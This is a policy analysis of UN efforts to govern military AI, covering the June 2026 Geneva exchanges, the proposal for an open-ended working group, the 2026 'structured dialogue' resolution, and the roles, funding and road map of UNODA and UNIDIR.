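### The informal exchanges of June 2026

UNODA hosted the exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare calls them the first of their kind under UN auspices. The programme had thirteen sessions, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, by Joris of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, and Siatitsa and Falchetta of Privacy International.

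The participants first discussed what "AI in the military domain" means, then the stages of the life cycle. Other sessions covered nuclear weapons, cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, unintended escalation, and the gap between advanced military powers and other states.

Governments from all regions took part, but some of the most important users and makers of military AI did not. The United States stayed away, and Joris and colleagues report that Israel and most of the large technology companies in the field took no active part. Russia and China attended, and Russia submitted a working paper.

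Experts described how armed forces already use AI to find targets and recommend courses of action to commanders. For finding targets, Klare cites the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Many participants worried that such systems speed up combat and leave people less time to think, which could cause civilian deaths or escalate a conflict by mistake. They also discussed errors and malfunctions. Many speakers insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

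The session on "existing and emerging normative proposals", meaning proposals for rules and standards, lasted a single hour. The Secretariat had budgeted for 18 hours of meetings over the three days. The proposals that participants made during the exchanges nevertheless varied widely:

- **A ban on AI in targeting.** Klare reports that participants considered a legally binding ban on the use of AI in targeting systems. Unlike a ban on autonomous weapons, it would also cover decision-support systems.
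- **A moratorium.** In Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026), the group asked states to stop using AI for the use of force, including in decision support, until international rules and effective safeguards exist.
- **A voluntary pledge.** States would promise to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. They would face no legal consequences for breaking the promise, and they would still have to agree whether a suggested target counts as part of such a decision.
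- **Checks on purchases.** Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, proposed that states examine suppliers before buying, make sure they can audit a system, and tell others about incidents. This advice addresses a particular concern of importing countries, which could come to depend on a foreign supplier for a system they cannot inspect.
- **Information exchanges.** States would share information voluntarily.

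Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The participants did not agree on any of the proposals, but they largely agreed that more talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do in the autumn.

The meeting's mandate was only to let states "further share perspectives", so the lack of agreement does not mean it failed. But it spent only an hour on the proposals, which the Assembly had specifically put on the agenda. Participants had time to list their ideas but not to work out, for example, how anyone would verify a ban on targeting software.

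### Human rights law and companies

Joris and colleagues accept that the exchanges usefully broadened a debate long focused on autonomous weapons. They mainly criticize governments for treating military AI as separate from civilian AI, even though armies increasingly buy it from companies that also serve civilian customers and often build on the same general-purpose models. They argue that this left human rights law and the companies themselves at the margins of the official sessions.

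Most of the legal discussion concerned humanitarian law. Human rights law, by contrast, also applies in peacetime and to a government's treatment of its own population. The difference matters when a government collects photographs of faces and records of people's movements for years, then uses them to train a system that suggests targets in a war. Humanitarian law applies to the attack but barely covers the earlier surveillance, which human rights law restricts. According to Joris and colleagues, participants largely treated such data as a neutral technical input and mentioned privacy only in passing.

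The mandate supports this criticism. The 2024 and 2025 resolutions both affirm that human rights law applies throughout the life cycle, and much of the life cycle takes place before any armed conflict. Neither resolution limits the discussion to humanitarian law. Joris and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the setting, since a disarmament office convened the meeting and most of the invited speakers specialised in humanitarian law. Representatives of the UN human rights office spoke at side events instead, though UNODA could have invited them to the main sessions without a new Assembly decision.

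A longer discussion of human rights would still have met resistance. India rejects human rights obligations in armed conflict, and the United States told the First Committee that human rights law was not relevant to the subject. India's position is hard to defend as a general statement of the law, because the International Court of Justice has held since 1996 that human rights protections do not simply end when a war begins. But delegates could easily have spent a session arguing over whether human rights law applies, without reaching the details of data collection.

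Military AI depends on private firms for computing power, many of its models, and much of its software and maintenance. Privacy International wants these firms to stop providing AI for the use of force until there are rules, and to publish which kinds of personal data they process for armed forces and on what legal basis. Joris and colleagues add that governments could impose human rights conditions when they buy AI, and that the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights already set out what companies should do.

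The exchanges were open to industry, but the UN cannot force companies to attend, so the mandate is not to blame for those that stayed away. Governments did not need companies present, however, to discuss how to regulate them. The REAIM summits have been better at attracting firms, although a company does not accept any duty by showing its products there.

The critics have a weaker case on whether military AI should be a separate subject. They want states to build on existing rules for AI in general, and Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR made a similar suggestion during the exchanges. Their examples include the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and General Assembly resolution 78/265 of 2024. But the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, the convention excludes national defence, and resolution 78/265 covers only the non-military domain.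 Governments deliberately kept military AI out of all three, so extending them to cover it would require new decisions.

A separate forum can also bring together officials who know how armies choose targets, and discuss escalation and nuclear command, which bodies for civilian AI have no mandate to consider. States could still borrow general principles on transparency, accountability and oversight from the civilian rules. These advantages justify a separate discussion, but holding one gives governments no good reason to leave out surveillance data or the companies that supply their armies.

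### The proposal for an open-ended working group

Much of the Geneva meeting was about next steps. According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many saw an open-ended working group (OEWG) as the obvious choice. China also supported a new UN process.

The Assembly's OEWG on cyber security, which finished its work in 2025, shows what such a group could add to three days of talks. It held eleven sessions and adopted its final report unanimously, and the Assembly then endorsed a permanent "Global Mechanism" to continue the work from 2026.

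| | Informal exchanges on military AI | OEWG on cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three days in June 2026 | Eleven sessions between 2021 and 2025 |
| Decisions | None | By consensus |
| Result | Factual summary by UNODA | Final report agreed by states |
| What followed | Talks on next steps in the First Committee | A permanent UN mechanism |

States that wanted an open-ended working group on military AI still had to decide what it would do. Several of them argued in Geneva that a group covering the whole field would achieve little, and that the group should focus on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

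The decision rule would be harder to settle. With majority voting, an OEWG could adopt recommendations over the objections of Russia or the United States, but those two governments might then ignore the group or stay away from it. A consensus rule, as Just Security points out, might make them more willing to join. Russia said in Geneva that it would accept a dialogue on military AI only if it worked by consensus and included all the major powers.

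The cyber talks offer some support for the consensus option. In 2025 the United States joined the consensus on the resolution endorsing the cyber group's report, though it formally dissociated itself from five of the report's paragraphs. A government can thus let a text pass and record its objections separately. The United States probably would not do the same for military AI, because it objects to any UN role in governing the technology and did not attend the exchanges.

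Timing was another problem because the First Committee would vote before the CCW review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, where governments were to decide the future of the GGE. Many states wanted to know that result before committing to a second process. Creating an OEWG in October might have drawn attention away from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, or duplicated them. Waiting would have meant losing time and momentum.

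Diplomats were also already busy. The UN had recently run working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and Just Security warns that states of all sizes struggle to keep up with them. A permanent process also costs more. The Secretariat estimates that the new cyber mechanism will cost just under $1 million in 2026, about thirteen times as much as the exchanges on military AI.

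Campaign groups might have less access to an OEWG than they had to the informal exchanges in June, which had less authority. According to Iran's statement to the First Committee, outside organisations can take part in the cyber mechanism only if no state objects, and then only in a consultative role. If states copied that rule for an OEWG, a single government could exclude a group that criticised its military.

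Just Security concluded in July 2026 that a resolution creating an open-ended working group (OEWG) would probably win broad support, but that states might not establish one soon.

### The 2026 resolution and the structured dialogue

The First Committee approved the third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), a report on the South Korean government's website. That was eight more than in the committee a year earlier and six more than in 2024. The increase does not necessarily mean that any of the main opponents had changed their minds, because 22 of the 193 members did not vote in favour, and these could include all ten states that had opposed the 2025 resolution or abstained. A separate resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states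 support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI instead of the proposed OEWG. This fits the gradual approach that the sponsors had announced in 2025, and it avoided launching a full working group just over two weeks before the CCW review conference. Both considerations may have influenced them, though neither is confirmed as the reason. The word "responsible" is unlikely to satisfy Mexico, which had asked who decides what it means.

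An OEWG is a familiar kind of UN body, normally with a chair, a series of formal sessions and a mandate to produce a report agreed by states. "Structured dialogue" has no such standard meaning. The name suggests more organisation than the informal exchanges had, but it does not by itself give participants the power to negotiate or adopt recommendations.

The practical difference from an OEWG therefore depends on the terms of the dialogue, most importantly whether states have to agree on a result. If they only exchange views and UNODA summarises them, no government can block the outcome, but nobody is committed to it. If states have to approve recommendations by consensus, these would carry more weight, but Russia or any other participant could block them. Length also matters, because a few days a year would allow little more than prepared statements, while several sessions would let delegations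 study one problem in detail and return with instructions from their capitals. Location affects who attends. Geneva has the diplomats and institutes that already work on autonomous weapons, but some small states find it easier to send someone to meetings in New York. For companies and campaign groups, the main issue is whether they can still participate fully, as they did in June.

The structured dialogue needs the approval of the full Assembly, which had started on the committee's texts by early December. On 4 December, CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported that the Assembly had adopted another First Committee text, a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. The Assembly may have adopted the military AI text on the same day, as it did in 2025, when it adopted more than 60 of the committee's texts in one day. But it did not adopt the 2024 resolution until 24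 December, so the Chinese vote alone does not prove that the dialogue has been approved. The Assembly is very unlikely to reject it, since 171 states voted for it in committee.

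## What does the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs do?

UNODA influences the discussion of military AI by drafting the Secretary-General's reports, preparing and summarising meetings, and informing delegations between them, though it cannot propose or vote on resolutions. All of this work requires judgement. For example, officials have to decide which points to include when governments request a summary of 31 national opinions, and how many hours to spend on definitions at a three-day meeting.

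### The Secretary-General's 2025 report

UNODA collected submissions for the Secretary-General's report A/80/78, which the General Assembly had requested in the 2024 resolution. On 12 February 2025, it sent a diplomatic note asking all member and observer states for their views. It also wrote to international organisations, the Red Cross, campaign groups, scientists and companies. It printed the replies received by 11 April in two annexes and put later ones on its website. The Secretary-General published the report in June 2025, and Bruun and colleagues describe it as the first from a Secretary-General on military AI.

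Governments therefore had two months to write a position on a subject many of them had never formally considered. Of the 31 states that replied in time, 15 were European and only one, Egypt, was African. The European Union also replied. China, Russia, India, Iran, Israel and Ukraine sent views, but the annex contains no American reply.

Eighteen other bodies responded. Twelve appear under civil society, including Stop Killer Robots and GC REAIM. The rest were three research groups (including UNIDIR), the Red Cross, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and Microsoft, the only company.

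UNODA's summary and the Secretary-General's conclusions take up 11 of the report's 151 pages, and the replies fill most of the rest. The summary covers only what states wrote, because the Assembly had asked for the other replies to go into an annex. The Red Cross's arguments therefore appear in the summary only if a government also made them.

States saw speed as one of AI's chief advantages, since software can analyse information and support decisions faster than people can. They also listed speed among the dangers, because it leaves commanders less time to decide. Several other features of AI appear on both sides in the same way:

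| Subject | Benefits that states described | Risks that states described |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster analysis and decisions | Less time to decide; unintended escalation |
| Accuracy | Fewer human errors and less harm to civilians | Errors in selecting targets; biased or poisoned data |
| Work done by machines | Safer bomb disposal and rescue operations | Loss of human control; too much trust in machines |
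| Weapons of mass destruction | Help in monitoring arms control agreements | Help in developing biological weapons |
| Public information | Detection of false or AI-generated content | Deepfakes and automated disinformation |

States also mentioned less familiar problems, such as high energy consumption and dependence on outside suppliers. Some pointed out that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that use AI.

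The lists are a good guide to what governments hoped for and worried about in early 2025. They are much weaker evidence about the technology, because the summary contains no test results or documented incidents to support them. UNODA did not rank the risks or weigh them against the benefits, because the Assembly had asked it to summarise opinions and ranking them would have meant taking sides.

### How the report records disagreement

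UNODA reported opinions with phrases such as "several States", "many States" and "the view was expressed", without naming the states behind each opinion or saying how many there were. Readers who want to know which state said what have to look through nearly 80 pages of national replies.

In its reply, for example, Argentina opposed "general or premature regulations" and asked for a clear distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses. Both points appear in the summary without Argentina's name. Other states may have made the same points, so readers cannot tell from the summary alone how many states held a given view.

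A more important example is the passage on human control, where UNODA printed both positions and proposed no compromise. Many states stressed that humans must keep control and responsibility at all times, and some used the phrase "meaningful human control". Others answered that nobody had defined such terms well enough. According to one view, "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military uses of AI.

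States also disagreed about what to do next:

- Some preferred a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present.
- Several wanted norms, rules and principles for military AI. Several opposed the idea of norms for "responsible" use because states had never agreed on it.
- Some thought the GGE in Geneva was the best place to discuss all military AI. Others objected that it has a narrower mandate and that not every state belongs to the CCW.
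- Several proposed a dedicated process such as an open-ended working group, but there was also a view that a new UN process would be inappropriate at this time.

This anonymous style makes it easier for governments to accept a summary as fair. A government can let the text stand without conceding anything, and rivals do not have to argue over how UNODA described each of them. However, it also omits information readers need to judge whether an agreement is possible. An objection from a state with a large military AI programme matters more to the success of any rules than one from a state with no programme, but the two can look the same in the summary.

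### What the Secretary-General recommended

UNODA put the Secretary-General's own conclusions in a final section of 12 paragraphs, separate from the summary. The Assembly had asked for a summary of views and a catalogue of proposals for rules, but its request did not mention conclusions. In this section the Secretary-General could take positions that would not belong in a summary of states' views.

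The Secretary-General, António Guterres, accepted that military AI could make operations more accurate and reduce human error. He called the affirmation that international law applies to military AI "an important baseline" but said states still had to work out how it applies. He described machines with the power and discretion to kill people as "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", although the Assembly had asked for the report to focus on subjects other than autonomous weapons.

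He urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also asked all states to examine how civilian AI ends up in military use and encouraged regional organisations to develop confidence-building measures, but he did not call for a treaty on military AI.

His one formal recommendation was that states take "concrete steps" at the Assembly's 2025 session towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on the subject. The replies had shown that governments disagreed about a new process, so he was taking a side, though he left the form of the process to them.

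Governments followed part of this advice. When the Netherlands presented the 2025 draft resolution, its delegate welcomed the report, according to the UN transcript. The Assembly then made the report's observations and conclusions the subject of the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva, but it did not set up a lasting process. The sponsors might have proposed talks even without the report, since several states had already asked for discussions at the UN, so the report's clearest effect was to supply the subjects for those talks.

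### Preparing the June 2026 exchanges

The Assembly had decided the meeting's length, city and main subjects, and who could attend. UNODA settled most of the rest. On 2 April, UNODA (2026) sent all missions a note with the dates. The note wrongly dates the resolution 5 December 2025, which may explain the same error in some published accounts.

The final agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), divided 18 hours as follows:

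| Subject | Hours |
|---|---|
| Opening and general statements | 2 |
| Terms and concepts | 1 |
| Current developments | 1.5 |
| Life cycle of military AI, from design to disposal | 4.5 |
| AI combined with other technologies | 1.5 |
| Cooperation and capacity-building | 1.5 |
| Existing initiatives by states and others | 2 |
| Proposals for rules | 1 |
| Next steps | 2 |
| Closing remarks | 1 |

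UNODA gave the life cycle a quarter of the time. It had good reason to, because the Assembly's resolutions list the stages of the life cycle, and the United Nations had called a "whole-of-life approach" critical in another of the Secretary-General's 2025 reports, on science and technology. But this left less time for the proposals that governments disagreed on most.

UNODA wrote guiding questions for most of the sessions, and they are neutral on most disputes. In the session on next steps, for example, delegates had to consider the "pros and cons of the various options" for continuing the talks. Another question, about the main aims of future discussions, assumed that there would be some, so a government that wanted the subject to leave the UN would have had to challenge the question before saying so. UNODA also asked what "responsibility" means in military AI, which gave Mexico and other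 critics of the term "responsible use" a chance to object to it.

The programme had eighteen experts from many countries and professions, including researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Russia's Diplomatic Academy and Johns Hopkins University in the United States. This allowed UNODA to include an American expert even though the American government stayed away. Microsoft, the Turkish defence firm HAVELSAN and the Indian drone maker ideaForge each provided one speaker. Two more came from UNIDIR and one from SIPRI, which has worked with UNODA on a joint project.

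The human rights campaigners who criticised the meeting wrote that most of the invited speakers specialised in humanitarian law. The agenda does not support this very well, since it lists only two of the 18 speakers as holding legal posts. Most of the others were engineers, policy researchers or scholars of international relations. UNODA also mentioned human rights law in its introductions to two of the three life-cycle sessions. The agenda does confirm the campaigners' point that the UN human rights office had no speaker.

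Representatives of the resolution's two sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, gave opening remarks on the first day and spoke again at the start of the debate on next steps, after a briefing by Nakamitsu. Other delegations spoke from the floor, and UNODA asked them to keep their general statements on the first morning to three minutes.

### The factual summary

Small Wars Journal (2026) noted on the day the exchanges opened that the UN does not usually broadcast informal consultations or publish transcripts of them, and warned that the meeting might be no more than an unrecorded discussion. The only document the Assembly had requested was UNODA's factual summary for the First Committee, where delegates could use it when negotiating the next text.

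Such a summary is most useful to people who did not attend. A First Committee delegate in New York may not have followed three days of talks in Geneva. Some governments publicise their own statements. NDTV, for example, reported that India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said at the exchanges that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". But it is hard to tell from separate national statements how many other governments agreed.

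In 2024 the Assembly requested a "substantive report", and the Secretary-General used it to recommend a new process. A summary that has to be "factual" leaves UNODA much less room for recommendations of its own.

Even so, an official who summarises a debate has to choose between "many" and "several", and decide whether to mention an objection that only one government made. Delegates can later quote the summary as evidence of what the meeting wanted.

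### The Military AI, Peace and Security Dialogues

UNODA also organises its own discussions, the Military AI, Peace and Security (MAPS) Dialogues, which have South Korean funding and involve no negotiations. According to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, they give states a neutral setting to learn about military AI and talk to researchers, companies and campaign groups.

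The 2025 series began with two public webinars in March, which drew 205 and 187 people. About half of the attendees came from member states. In July, 33 delegates met in person under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. UNODA reports high participation from the global South at all three events, but only one African government sent a written reply for the Secretary-General's report.

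The timing was useful because the webinars took place while governments were writing those replies, and the July meeting fell between the report's publication and the First Committee's autumn session. Officials with little experience of military AI could hear nine experts discuss it when they had to draft a national position. It is hard to know how many used what they learned.

Participants in 2025 divided the needs for capacity-building, meaning help for states that lack skills or resources, into people, processes and technology.

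The first need was for staff from several professions, including commanders, engineers, lawyers and policy officials. All of them, not only the technical specialists, should learn the limits of AI and the mental habits that lead people to trust it too much. Participants also discussed the opposite mistake, in which operators ignore a correct warning because it contradicts what they already believe. Training should therefore include drills on when to switch a system off or ask a superior to review its output.

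Under processes, participants suggested that states share the non-secret parts of their legal reviews and basic methods for testing and buying AI. A single test before purchase would not be enough, since an update to the software or its data can change how a system behaves. Under technology, they asked for evaluation tools that more countries could use and secure ways to share test data without giving up control of it.

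These ideas would help an importing country check a supplier's claims for itself. They are relatively uncontroversial, because a government can support better training without accepting any limit on its weapons. UNODA did not say what they would cost or who would pay. Its account summarizes what unnamed participants said, so it does not commit any state.

UNODA also publishes a companion podcast, PodMAPS, which had four episodes on the website of the dialogues, UNODA's *Military AI, Peace & Security*.

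### Engineers, diplomats and "human control"

The first session of 2026, a webinar on 7 May with more than 160 participants, prepared delegations for the Geneva exchanges by examining words that engineers and diplomats use differently. Ulysse Richard of UNODA moderated the panel and wrote an account of it, *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI*. Some panellists argued that engineers define a term narrowly so that they can measure it, while lawyers and diplomats may deliberately leave room for interpretation (Richard, 2026).

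"Human control" is a difficult term because engineers need details that diplomats may prefer to leave out. An engineer who has to build it into a system needs to know who can stop the system, at what point, and how many seconds that person will have. Without those details, governments can accept the phrase while still disagreeing about what it requires them to do. The panel also discussed the American directive on autonomy in weapons, which uses the standard "appropriate human judgment". American allies and international organisations may define that standard differently.

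Some of the other terms have equally practical consequences:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers that a model gives on a particular set of test data. If a program correctly labels 95 of 100 test photographs, its accuracy is 95 per cent. But if all the photographs show vehicles in summer, this figure is a poor guide to its performance in snow.
- **Predictability** is broader. It requires people to anticipate how a weapon will behave in all the circumstances in which they expect to use it. A minister who hears "95 per cent accurate" and understands "predictable" will trust the system too much.
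- **Explainability** is the ability to understand why a system produced a particular output. The panellists considered this an unsolved problem for complex models.
- **Traceability** is the ability to follow a result back through the data, design and training of the system. Investigators need it to find out what went wrong after a failure.

The panellists also described a gap in responsibility between companies and governments. A company may say that the army using its product is responsible for using it lawfully, while officials assume that the company dealt with the legal questions in the design. If each relies on the other, the legal checks might not get done. Some panellists wanted governments to slow down their purchases to leave time for proper testing. In February, speakers on the opening panel of the REAIM summit in A Coruña had recommended speeding purchases up.

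Panellists disagreed about how far the technology itself is to blame for civilian deaths. Some linked casualty rates in current operations to misplaced trust and misunderstood terms. Another mainly blamed people for handing over control, and argued that certain armed forces had greatly reduced civilian casualties over two decades of using large armed drones. The disagreement matters for regulation because stricter technical standards would do little about a commander who approves every suggestion without looking at it.

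Several panellists wanted states to develop a shared framework, and the discussion also covered a list of technically grounded definitions that would distinguish between military functions. Five weeks later, the Geneva exchanges included an hour on terminology. One of the three panellists, Zena Assaad of the Australian National University, also spoke there. The webinar helped delegates prepare for an official discussion of the subject, but the opinions of three experts are a narrow basis for definitions that 193 states would have to accept.

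### Neutrality, mandates and money

UNODA's neutrality affects even the Secretary-General's conclusions. In A/80/78 he expressed concern about reported uses of AI in current wars, including in densely populated areas, but he did not name a war, an army or a system. The Secretariat would have to work with the governments concerned at the next meeting.

UNODA is neutral but still engages with the REAIM process. On 16 October 2025, Nakamitsu spoke at a UN side event on the report of GC REAIM, together with the Dutch and South Korean disarmament ambassadors, according to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. Three weeks later, the First Committee voted on the draft by the same two governments. A government that already sees REAIM as a narrow group could regard the appearance as partial, although speaking at an event does not mean endorsing its hosts, and UNODA has to know what is happening outside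 the UN.

The office's formal tasks also depend on what the Assembly requests. UNODA could not turn the Geneva talks into a negotiation, or extend them by a week if delegates ran out of time. It can organise webinars between official meetings, but these have no authority over states.

A lack of money also limits the office. The UN's cash shortage had put even the inexpensive Geneva exchanges in doubt. The MAPS Dialogues depend on outside funding, and UNODA ended its account of the 2025 series by saying it was seeking money for 2026. South Korea supported the series again. Otherwise, UNODA would have had to find another donor or do without the webinar that prepared delegations for Geneva.

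## What does UNIDIR do?

UNIDIR researches military AI, advises governments, trains officials and organises meetings. It has more freedom than UNODA because its researchers can publish recommendations under their own names and it can work for a group of states as well as for the whole UN. It has used this freedom to become closely involved in the REAIM summits.

### Trustees and donors

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, a group of experts who advise the Secretary-General, also acts as UNIDIR's board of trustees. In 2026 it had 15 regular members, mostly professors, heads of research institutes and former ministers or diplomats, and none was a serving government official. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, a retired Indian ambassador, chaired it. The members met as trustees in January and June to review the institute's work and finances, according to the United Nations report on the board. The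 Secretary-General appoints UNIDIR's director, who reports to the General Assembly every year.

Governments influence UNIDIR more through funding than through its board. Geiss's annual report to the United Nations (2026) puts 2025 revenue at $12.7 million, down from $14.3 million in 2024 but slightly above the figure given to the trustees in January. UNIDIR spent $13.6 million that year and covered the difference with money left over from earlier years.

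| Donor | Contribution in 2025 |
|---|---|
| European Union | $2,026,000 |
| Germany | $1,967,000 |
| Switzerland | $953,000 |
| Norway | $930,000 |
| Italy | $920,000 |
| Canada | $752,000 |
| Spain | $596,000 |
| Netherlands | $575,000 |
| South Korea | $453,000 |
| United Kingdom | $388,000 |
| Microsoft | $250,000 |
| France | $201,000 |
| United States | $150,000 |
| Russia | $100,000 |
| China | $20,000 |

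European governments and the European Union provided more than four fifths of the voluntary contributions. All five permanent members of the Security Council contributed for the fourth year in a row, but together they gave only about $860,000. UNIDIR also refunded $299,830 to the United States that year, about twice what the country gave.

Donors tied 44 per cent of their money to specific purposes and another 49 per cent to one of the institute's programmes, leaving UNIDIR free to spend the remaining 7 per cent as it chose. A donor can therefore decide which subjects UNIDIR has the money to study, although these conditions do not let it dictate a report's findings.

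By the middle of 2026, UNIDIR had received $13.2 million from 36 donors, up from $7.8 million from 21 donors a year earlier. The trustees then approved a baseline budget of $15 million for 2027 and a larger one of $18.5 million in case more money arrives. UNODA had assessed the institute's needs and concluded that the regular UN budget should pay for five more senior posts, at a cost of $1.3 million. The trustees agreed not to press for this while the UN was cutting its spending.

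The Security and Technology Programme does most of UNIDIR's work on military AI and also covers cyber security. In 2025 it had 20.5 of the institute's 77 posts, more than any other programme.

### The 2025 road map

UNIDIR published its broadest set of proposals on military AI, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, in July 2025. In it, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) argue that governments discuss AI in specialised bodies, such as those for autonomous weapons and cyber security, but no permanent body considers military AI as a whole. They think this could leave gaps in the rules for malicious actors to exploit. They credit REAIM and the US-led Political Declaration with widening the debate beyond autonomous weapons, but point out that neither is universal.

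The subtitle describes the road map as "evidence-based", and the evidence comes mainly from UNIDIR's earlier research and its discussions with states and experts. The reference list has 18 UNIDIR publications and one outside paper, which two of the road map's authors wrote. The road map is therefore a good summary of what UNIDIR has learned, but not an independent test of its proposals. For example, it contains no trial of whether exchanging information about AI makes rival armies trust each other more.

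Persi Paoli and colleagues begin with the meaning of "military domain", which varies between countries. Some armies only fight wars, while others also guard borders, help the police or deliver medical supplies to remote areas. The authors therefore divide military operations into four groups:

- armed conflict
- other operations that may require force, such as those against pirates or terrorists
- support for national security, including border control and the protection of infrastructure
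- assistance, such as disaster relief and peacekeeping

The legal questions differ between these groups. The categories can also overlap, because a counter-terrorism operation may become violent enough to count as an armed conflict. Persi Paoli and colleagues want international rules to be flexible enough for all these situations. That would let more countries take part, although rules that suit every army may have to be very general.

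UNIDIR's account of the benefits of military AI includes reducing civilian harm, which campaigners against the technology tend to doubt. Software could combine data on a bomb's blast radius, the number of people nearby and the time of day to advise a commander whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. It might also suggest a safer tactic. These benefits depend on reliable data and on a commander who knows when to distrust the software's advice.

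The risks include attacks on the software. In data poisoning, an enemy inserts false examples into the training data so that the system learns the wrong patterns. A sponge attack overloads a system with requests that look legitimate. Persi Paoli and colleagues also describe "flash wars", in which two sides' automated systems react to each other so quickly that a crisis escalates before anyone can intervene. This is plausible, but they give no case of it happening.

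The road map has ten recommendations, seven of them for individual governments and armed forces:

| Level | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| United Nations | 1. Set up a process to discuss military AI as a whole |
| Regions | 2. Use regional organisations to develop guidelines and share practices; 3. Start dialogues between regions |
| National governments and armed forces | 4. Write a national strategy; 5. Create oversight bodies and review procedures; 6. Adopt transparency and accountability measures; 7. Improve data quality; 8. Manage systems from design to disposal; 9. Train personnel; 10. Update doctrine and rules of engagement |

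Under the first recommendation, states would start by agreeing on core principles for responsible military AI, taking wording from texts they have already accepted, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the GGE's guiding principles. They could later develop these into voluntary norms through a code of conduct or a political declaration, with separate technical documents on subjects such as testing. The model is the UN's programme on small arms, which combines a political commitment with a more technical instrument on tracing weapons.

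The UN process could also produce confidence-building measures. States might notify each other before certain exercises with AI-enabled systems, so that a neighbour does not mistake drone swarm training for preparations to attack. They might also report accidents and near misses so that other armies could learn from them. This would require armies to disclose their own failures to rivals, which many would be reluctant to do.

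Persi Paoli and colleagues avoid the dispute over new treaties by writing that voluntary norms would not prevent states from negotiating binding rules on particular uses, such as autonomous weapons. This lets governments on both sides accept the road map but does not help them decide when voluntary norms are enough.

The national recommendations are easier to carry out because a government can follow them without anyone else's agreement. For example, it could keep detailed logs of decisions about AI systems and include technical experts in accident investigations. It could also repeat its legal review of a system before deployment and plan for the system's disposal, so that old military software does not end up with armed groups. The ten steps come without cost estimates or a ranking, so a small defence ministry would have to work out where to start.

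UNIDIR also submitted the road map to the UN, as Persi Paoli and colleagues' contribution under the General Assembly's 2024 resolution.

### Advice and training for governments

UNIDIR also published a briefing note to help states write their views for that consultation, as Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) mention in a paper for GC REAIM, the expert commission. The note was useful given the short deadline, and it gave UNIDIR a chance to shape how states described the subject before the Secretary-General summarised their views.

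In 2024, UNIDIR published draft guidelines to help countries write national strategies for AI in security and defence. In them, Persi Paoli and colleagues say a strategy should identify which uses of AI the country will pursue or avoid, how it will govern data and test systems, and who will carry out and update the plan. They want the justice and science ministries to take part as well as the defence ministry. A strategy written by the armed forces alone might neglect legal review or civilian expertise.

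The institute's AI Policy Portal is a multilingual website that maps national policies on AI. Officials drafting a strategy can use it to see what other governments have published. The portal and a similar one on cyber security had more than 60,000 views from more than 55,000 users in 2025, according to the director's report to the United Nations. That is little more than one view per user, so few people can have used the portals repeatedly. Because the AI portal relies on published policies, it also has little to offer on countries that keep theirs secret.

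UNIDIR also trains diplomats. Its Women in AI Fellowship brings women diplomats to Geneva each year to study AI and the law and policy around it. In 2025 the fellowship received more than 250 applications from 90 countries. UNIDIR and UNODA also run a general course on disarmament, which 47 Geneva-based diplomats took that year. Such training matters most for small delegations, where one person may have to cover AI, nuclear weapons and landmines.

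### Work with companies

UNIDIR launched its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in 2024 with Microsoft's support. The multi-year project brings together companies, researchers, officials and civil society from different regions. Afina moderated a session in June 2025 that had a speaker from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025). UNIDIR also works with Tsinghua University in Beijing through RAISE. So Chinese experts can discuss military AI with Western companies even though their government has declined to endorse the last two REAIM documents.

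UNIDIR is also working with the UN human rights office on the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies. The guidelines are meant to turn existing international law into practical measures. A government could use them when deciding what to ask of a supplier. The human rights office has a more direct role in this work than it had in the June 2026 exchanges.

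Microsoft, the Japan Defense Technology Foundation and Hitachi America have collaborated on the framework. In February 2026, UNIDIR invited more companies to join and told them that taking part "does not imply endorsement or entail binding commitments" (UNIDIR, 2026). These terms make it easier for companies to contribute technical knowledge, but they also let companies help write the guidelines without promising to follow them.

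Microsoft's position is particularly delicate because it helps fund the programme that is drafting standards for its own industry. Its $250,000 was only about 2 per cent of UNIDIR's revenue in 2025, so the institute does not depend on it. The involvement of the human rights office provides a further check. The final guidelines will be a better test, especially whether following them would require companies to do anything they would not have done anyway.

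### Regional consultations before the summits

UNIDIR's largest contribution to REAIM has been the regional consultations. South Korea and the Netherlands organised five of them in the first half of 2024, before the Seoul summit, in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. Their partners were Chile, Costa Rica, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye, according to UNIDIR's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*. Spain joined the two founders in convening the 2025 round, before the summit in A Coruña:

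| Region | Place | Dates in 2025 | Host or co-host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul | 20-21 May | South Korea |
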